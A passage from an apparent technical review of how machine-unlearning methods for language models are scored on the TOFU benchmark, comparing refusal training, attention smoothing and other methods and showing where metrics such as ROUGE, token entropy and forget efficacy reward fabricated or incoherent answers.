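| What the model learns to write | Answers, 1% | Reasoning, 1% | Answers, 10% | Reasoning, 10% |
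|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" as the answer only | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| "I don't know" as both reasoning and answer | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Reasoning that ends in doubt | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The reasoning above the refusal still contains most of the content the model was meant to forget, even though the score of 0.92 suggests near-perfect forgetting. A user who sees both the reasoning and the refusal would still get that content.

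The third kind of training comes closest to producing a contextual refusal. The model works through the question, becomes less sure and ends by saying that it can't answer. This doesn't raise any of the scores. Any resemblance to the original reasoning lowers the result, even if it comes only from discussing the same question. Token entropy, which could at least rule out repetitive nonsense, is part of the utility score but not of either forgetting score.

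The results also depend on how the model generates its answer. After training to write "I don't know" in both its reasoning and its answer, the model seemed to have forgotten everything by the fourth pass through the data. But when Yoon and colleagues forced it to skip its reasoning, its answers again overlapped strongly with the true ones. ROUGE scores also need a baseline here, because the model's answers already had an overlap of 0.40 with the forget-set answers before any training on them.

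### Attention smoothing: coherent but invented

Zare Zade and colleagues set out to prevent gibberish. Their method changes attention, the mechanism by which a language model decides how much each earlier word should influence the next one. They divide the attention scores by a temperature $\tau$ above 1:

$$\text{Attention} = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\tau\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

The matrix product $QK^\top$ holds the scores between words, $d$ is a fixed scale and $V$ holds the words' content. Suppose two earlier words have scaled scores of 4 and 0. Their weights are 0.98 and 0.02 at $\tau = 1$, but 0.85 and 0.15 at $\tau = 2.3$, the value used for TOFU. This blurring makes names and other facts much harder to recall but affects words such as "is" and "the" less. The researchers then train the normal model to imitate the blurred one on the forget set.

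After unlearning, the model usually gives a fluent but invented answer. When asked to name the author born in Astana on 7 February 1952, it repeated the details of the question and named "the celebrated author Yevgeny Grinch". The true answer is Nikolai Abilov.

They also changed forget efficacy by removing before-and-after similarity, adding token entropy on the forget set and replacing the ordinary average with a harmonic mean. The table compares both versions on the 10 percent set. Each team trained its own models, so small differences mean little.

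| Method | Forget efficacy, Yuan and colleagues | Forget efficacy, Zare Zade and colleagues | Token entropy, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent with retain training | 0.93 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| NPO-RT | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| "I don't know" training with answer preservation | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.98 |
| Attention smoothing | not tested | 0.79 | 0.79 |

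Under the new version, a model can no longer score well by repeating one word. But token entropy detects only repetition, so a jumble of unrelated words would still pass. Refusals already scored slightly below NPO-RT's partly repetitive answers, and the new version widens the gap. This is because the refusing model still assigns a high probability to the true answers, which sharply lowers its score under the harmonic mean.

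Zare Zade and colleagues don't explain why they left out before-and-after similarity. Leaving it out favors methods that invent answers, since an invented sentence in the original format would probably resemble the original answer. Their formula also has no penalty for misleading the user. When they combined attention smoothing with refusal training, forget efficacy rose to 0.87 and utility to 0.76, so openly declining to answer doesn't have to lower scores on these measures.

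### How each measure treats the six kinds of response

The table shows how each measure should score the six kinds of response to a forgotten question. An asterisk marks a prediction no study has tested. The other entries follow from a definition or from averages for methods that mostly give that kind of response. For the entailment score, "yes" means the true answer follows from the response.

| Measure | Compares the response with | True answer | Invented answer | Template refusal | Contextual refusal | Repeated question | Gibberish |
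|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L recall | True answer, by words | High | Middle | Near 0 | Low to middle* | Low to middle* | Near 0 |
| Consistency score | Question | Middle to high* | Middle to high* | Low | Middle to high* | Near 1 | Low* |
| Refusal Quality (cosine version) | Sample refusals | Low* | Low to middle | Highest* | Fairly high | Low* | Low* |
| Token entropy | Nothing else | High | High | High | High* | High* | Low if repetitive, high if varied* |
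| Before-and-after similarity | Original model's response | Near 1 | Middle to high* | Near 0 | Middle* | Middle to high* | Near 0 |
| Entailment score | True answer, by meaning | Yes | Usually no | No | No* | No* | No |
| FADE | Retained model's distribution | Fairly far* | Near | Far | Far* | Far* | Far |
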